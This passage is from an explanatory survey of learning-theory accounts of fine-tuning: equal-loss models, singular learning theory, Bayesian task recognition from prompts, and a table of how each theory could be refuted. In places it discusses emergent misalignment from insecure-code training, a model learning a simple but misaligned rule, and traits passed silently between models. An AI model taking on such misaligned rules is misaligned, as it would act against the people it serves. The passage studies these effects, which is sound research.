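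They also found that as they compressed a model further, it lost memorised facts sooner than its ability to recognise structured patterns. Compression could therefore test for contamination. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains came from memorised answers, compression should remove them faster than it removes gains on new problems.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Classical theory is about whether a model that does well on its training data will do well on new data from the same source. For a model that reads a huge corpus once, the training loss is nearly enough to answer this question. Each passage is new when the model predicts it, so the loss already measures performance on new text.

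Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that theorists should therefore study how models with the same test loss differ. They trained a small language model on strings such as "aabb", made of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Then they gave it beginnings that break this pattern, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still completed the string with equal numbers of both letters. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. They also used extra training to push one model towards the equal-numbers rule and another away from it. These two models had the same test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

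Test loss can't distinguish these models because the unusual beginnings never occur in the test data. Emergent misalignment raises the same problem in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the field as made up of several approaches and says that foundation models (large pretrained models) need new explanatory objects.

The argument is weaker when training data repeats. Web text contains many near-copies, so it is only approximately true that a model sees each text once. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset many times, which brings back the classical risk of overfitting.

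### When a simpler but worse solution wins

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, compares solutions by how many nearby parameter settings work almost as well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to AI alignment. The theory assigns each solution u a cost, and after n examples Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower cost:

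cost(u) ≈ n · ℓ(u) + λ(u) · ln n

Here ℓ(u) is the average loss and λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions in broad, flat regions. Such solutions are simpler in that they require less precise parameters.

Suppose the intended solution has λ = 30, and a cruder one has λ = 10 but a loss that is 0.01 higher per example. After 1,000 examples, the crude solution's total loss is 10 higher, but its complexity penalty is 20 × ln 1,000 = 138 lower, so it is preferred. The two solutions are about level after 20,000 examples. After 100,000, the crude solution's total loss is 1,000 higher and its complexity penalty is only 230 lower, so the intended solution is preferred. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a model could learn a simple but misaligned rule in this way even when the intended rule fits the data better.

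If the two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one's advantage grows with ln n, so more data of the same kind never helps the more complex one. A narrow and a broad way of fitting insecure code may have the same loss, and the theory would then predict a lower λ for the broad one. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that the broad solution is more stable, but stability isn't a measurement of λ.

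The theory also links a model's internal structure to its data. Small language models learn common word pairs first, then longer phrases, then structures such as nested brackets. Patterns that explain more of the data tend to form earlier and more firmly, which may be why training can easily strengthen widespread features, such as those that represent bad characters.

The formula's main weakness is that it describes Bayesian inference with many examples. Gradient descent doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior, and the idea that more training steps act like more examples is a hypothesis.

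### Recognising a task

A Bayesian account can also explain why wrong labels sometimes do little harm. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that pretraining teaches a model many tasks, and that the examples in a prompt help it recognise which one it faces. For examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ,

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) · Π P(xᵢ | task) · P(yᵢ | xᵢ, task)

The inputs have their own factor, so they are evidence about the task even if the labels aren't.

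Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The task could be to judge sentiment, or it could be an unrelated task in which both labels are equally likely. The model initially assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 against sentiment, but each review is four times as likely to appear in a sentiment task as in the other. The inputs alone multiply the odds of sentiment by 4⁸ = 65,536, to about 66 to 1 in favour.

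The effect of the labels depends on how accurate the model expects them to be in a real sentiment task. With an expected accuracy of 80%, a correct label multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and a wrong one by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The table gives the final probability of the sentiment task:

| Labels in the prompt | Model expects 80% accuracy | Model expects 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.96% | 99.6% |
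| Half correct, as with random labels | 92% | 98% |
| All wrong | 4% | 92% |

Random labels barely affect the result because the model recognises the task from the reviews and can then apply what it learned in pretraining. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that real models' accuracy on many classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly when random labels replaced the correct ones in the prompt.

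Flipped labels are a harder test. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that large models tended to follow flipped labels in the prompt, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meaning. The left-hand column could describe the large models and the right-hand column the small ones. To follow the flipped labels, a model would also need to consider a reversed sentiment task. But this explanation relies on an expected accuracy chosen after the results were known. It would be more convincing if researchers measured that expectation first and used it to predict how each model would respond.

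The account also fits some newer results. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, training on random tokens changed maths scores much more when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a problem. Such an instruction is strong evidence about the task. If fine-tuning works in a similar way, insecure code should be evidence of a malicious author, but much weaker evidence if the user asked for insecure code. This roughly matches the results on emergent misalignment.

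Other results fit badly with the idea that a model simply updates its beliefs. If it did, it shouldn't matter whether it met the examples in training or in a prompt. Yet a model that could acquire a preference for owls by training on number lists couldn't identify the animal from thousands of those lists in its prompt. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that a model recognises tasks by updating its beliefs. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can match the pretraining distribution almost perfectly and still fail to learn from examples in a prompt, because long prompts of that kind are so rare that failing on them hardly affects the loss.

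### Which theories could turn out to be wrong

| Theory | What it helps explain | What it leaves out | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent label noise | Students that outperform weak teachers; learning from a noisy verifier | Mistakes that the model can learn to exploit | Scattered and concentrated mistakes do equal harm at the same error rate |
| Implicit bias | Harmless memorisation; broad behaviour from narrow data | Which rule is "closest" in a deep network | Fine-tuning regularly passes over a nearer solution that fits as well |
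| Linearised fine-tuning | Traits passed between copies of a model; tiny but effective updates | Large or unstable changes | Training on A affects B far more than training on B affects A |
| PAC-Bayes | Accuracy on new questions of the same kind | Behaviour on other subjects | None, because it is a theorem |
| Singular learning theory | Early preference for crude rules | How gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference | At equal loss, training prefers solutions with a higher λ |
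| Bayesian task recognition | Harmless random labels in prompts | Learning that works in training but not in prompts | Random labels do as much harm as flipped ones |

In linearised fine-tuning, K is the same whichever input comes first, so transfer between two inputs should be equally strong in both directions under plain gradient descent with equal errors. Malladi and colleagues show that this symmetry disappears for an optimiser resembling Adam early in training, so a fair test would have to use plain gradient descent. Such a test could fine-tune one model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice, then measure how much the first model's medical advice and the second model's code change. Comparing the two effects could show how far the linear approximation holds.

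The theory of label noise has had the most direct tests so far. It correctly predicts that concentrated mistakes do more harm than scattered ones, but the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the questions reversed shows that the error rate alone isn't enough to predict the harm. A PAC-Bayes bound is valid whenever its assumptions hold, but it can be too loose to be useful.

None of the six theories predicts that coin-flip rewards should steadily improve a model. Implicit bias and linearised training can describe how a small change to the model spreads, but not what causes it.
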